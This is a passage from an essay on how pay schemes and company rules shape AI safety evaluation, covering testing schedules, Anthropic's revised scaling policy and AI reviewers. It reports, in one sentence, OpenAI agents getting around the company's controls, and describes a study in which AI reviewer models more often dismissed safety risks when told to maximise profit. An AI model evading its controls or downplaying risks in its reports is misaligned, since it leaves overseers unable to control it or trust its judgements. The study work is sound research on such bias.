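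In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Most of the sources were anonymous, and faster tests are not always worse. But the complaint was about the schedule, and nobody suggested that a bonus would have helped.

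An invented example shows why time can matter more than effort. Suppose an evaluator has a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden danger in each week of testing. Her chance of finding it rises to 19 percent over two weeks and 94 percent over 26. If a bonus made her diligent enough to raise her weekly chance to 15 percent, she would still be less likely to find the danger in one week than in two weeks without the bonus.

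Anthropic also faces pressure on its release schedule. Its prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The company released a new version of its Opus model 10 days after Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing the pace of development. CBS News reports that it also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

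Even if the evaluator finds a danger in time, executives can overrule her. Suppose better pay raises her chance of catching a danger from 60 to 80 percent, but executives act on only a quarter of her warnings. The company then stops 20 percent of dangerous releases instead of 15 percent. If executives acted on half of her warnings, the company would stop 30 percent even without the change in pay.

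The pauses of 2026 show that executives will sometimes stop work at considerable cost. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models after its agents got around its controls, and it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August. But the companies announced these pauses themselves and kept control over when to resume. Public accounts don't describe any evaluator who could have imposed a pause or prevented the company from ending one.

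The training pauses also followed incidents that executives could hardly dispute, so the pauses are weaker evidence of what happens when an evaluator reports a 5 percent chance of something that hasn't happened yet.

A company could use pay to deter executives from overruling safety staff. If an executive released a model over a written objection, and the danger described in the objection later appeared, the company could cancel the executive's deferred pay. But that would give executives a reason to discourage people from putting objections in writing. Setting a minimum testing period that only the board could shorten would be simpler and wouldn't involve pay.

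### Evaluators who object to everything

If a pay scheme punishes an evaluator for harm but not for needless delay, her safest choice is to object to every release. She could also protect herself by listing 60 dangers in a report and saying she can't rule out any of them. The report would then contain a warning about almost anything that goes wrong, but it wouldn't help executives decide which danger to work on first.

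Doctors face a similar incentive, because patients can sue them for missing a disease but rarely for ordering an unnecessary test. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that directly limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests some of the extra care had protected doctors more than patients. Evaluators' mistakes could hurt far more people, so it is reasonable for them to be considerably more cautious than doctors, but within limits.

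In theory, a small fine for needless delay would balance the incentives. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and a delay costs $50 million, or 0.5 percent as much. Delaying a release is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above about 0.5 percent. An evaluator who would lose $160,000 after a disaster would choose the same threshold if she lost $800 for each needless delay, because $800 is 0.5 percent of $160,000.

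It is hard to know which delays were needless, because if a company holds a model back and fixes it, nobody learns whether the original would have caused a disaster. The right fine would also change with every model, since some could do much more damage than others.

A better approach is to ask the evaluator for probabilities and reward her for accurate ones. One method, the quadratic scoring rule, starts with a bonus of, say, $10,000 and deducts

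$10,000 × (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This turns the Brier score described earlier into money. Part of her average deduction depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the rest grows with the gap between what she reports and what she believes, so she loses least by being honest. If she believes the chance is 5 percent and says so, she loses $475 on average. If she exaggerates it to 50 percent to protect herself, she loses $2,500. Under this rule, she can't cheaply call all 60 dangers likely.

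The rule is weakest for the rare disasters that matter most. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent and she reports 0.1 percent, she understates the risk by a factor of 10 but loses only 81 cents more on average than if she had reported the true chance. The company would also have to wait a very long time to find out whether she was right.

A developer should use paid forecasts for events that are fairly common and soon resolved. It could ask evaluators whether outside testers will get past a model's filter within 90 days, or whether a second team will find a flaw the first team missed. These questions can be answered even if the company delays the release. The payments should be small, because an evaluator who bet that outsiders would break a filter could profit by telling them how. An evaluator's record on common events may also be a poor guide to her judgement about rare ones.

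### Rules the company can rewrite

A company that writes its own pay scheme can weaken it when it becomes expensive. Anthropic's pledge to pause illustrates how this might happen, although it concerned safeguards, not pay.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026, in the third version of the policy.

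Anthropic (2026) explained that the levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers.

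Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down while others didn't, less careful developers could take the lead. One executive told TIME that making such commitments alone didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher level, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. An executive who would lose her bonus when a model crossed a threshold would have the same incentive, and might press evaluators to decide that the model had fallen just short.

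Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because an escape clause in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors weren't using similar ones. They think it is better to be honest about this than to leave a promise in the policy that the company wouldn't follow. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular risk reports.

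Anthropic had revised a promise before. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model with third-level protections without having fully defined the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level, though Obsolete found this less specific than the original promise.

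Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. An earlier update clarified that the company can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

Suppose Anthropic had tied $1 million of an executive's bonus to keeping the original pledge, and a model had crossed a threshold in March 2026 without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had dropped the pledge by then, so she would have kept her bonus without breaking any rule. She would also have had a financial reason to support the new policy, even if there were other good reasons for it.

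Putting a pay scheme in a safety employee's contract doesn't prevent it from being weakened if she and the company both want weaker terms, because only they have to agree to the change. A scheme that protects the public therefore needs someone else's consent, such as a regulator's or an independent trustee's, before the company can relax it.

Anthropic has some separation of this kind because its compensation committee consists entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express. But the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, and four of the seven founders can decide how to use it on an ordinary issue, Mint reports. The founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their equity are voluntary and revocable, according to Sloan.

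A pay scheme that nobody could change might keep paying evaluators to run a test that had stopped working, or penalize executives for moving people to more urgent work. One compromise is to let the company change the rules for future awards but keep the old rules for pay it has already granted. Executives could then relax next year's terms but would still be held to the old rules for last year's release.

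### Reviewers without pay

Deferred pay and clawback can only influence reviewers who are people. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code, according to Mint. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of its important development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. An AI reviewer has no shares or bonus to lose, but its instructions can still bias it.

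*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) tested how an instruction to pursue profit affects AI reviewers. Eight language models reviewed documents for an invented company that makes cleaning products. Each document described a possible safety problem and included a reassuring explanation from one of the company's experts. In one document, near misses were several times more common on the night shift, and a manager attributed this to a strong reporting culture.

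The study tested eight AI models with three versions of the instructions. The first contained only a description of the job and the company's policies. The second added that the model's main objective was to maximise profitability, and that it should neither escalate routine problems nor miss serious ones. The third spelled out the costs of both mistakes. The study ran each combination of model, document and instruction 50 times, for 3,600 trials in all. A panel of three AI models, including one of the eight being tested, judged the answers.

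| Instruction | Change in answers that dismissed the risk | Share recommending that the board be told |
|---|---|---|
| No profit objective | – | 74.4% |
| Maximise profitability | +6.8 percentage points | 60.5% |
| Maximise profitability, with costs on both sides | +5.4 percentage points | 66.0% |

At a company with 200 such reports a year, the simple profit instruction would keep about 28 from reaching the board. The models noticed the risks, since more than 99 percent of their written reasoning mentioned them. But they more often used profit as a reason to dismiss a risk and less often as a reason to investigate it.

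Changing the wording didn't help much. In a further test on four models, an instruction to use "sound business judgment" raised dismissals by 7.2 points. One that combined profit with safety raised them by 6.4 points, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. An instruction to pursue safety alone barely changed dismissals compared with giving no objective. Removing the profit objective therefore seems more useful than adding a safety objective to it.

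The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks about 21 points more often under the profit instruction, while models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba barely changed. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini shrank from about 20 points to 3 when it used more computation to reason. The models tested were older or smaller than the best available in September 2026, so a developer's newest model might be less susceptible.

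So's experiment deliberately used ambiguous cases. When a document described an obvious and serious danger, every model escalated it regardless of its instructions. Each trial also used a single document from a fictional manufacturer rather than months of evidence about an AI model. The experiment is decent evidence that a business objective can bias some AI reviewers in borderline cases, but it doesn't show how large the bias would be inside an AI developer.

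Borderline cases are common in a risk evaluator's work, and one instruction could affect every review by a company's AI systems. A developer could test for this by giving its AI reviewer the same reports with and without the company's objectives and comparing how many it escalates. A person should also read a sample of the reports it did not escalate. Pay can still influence the manager who writes the reviewer's instructions, and a manager with a launch bonus may well think "use sound business judgment" is harmless to add.
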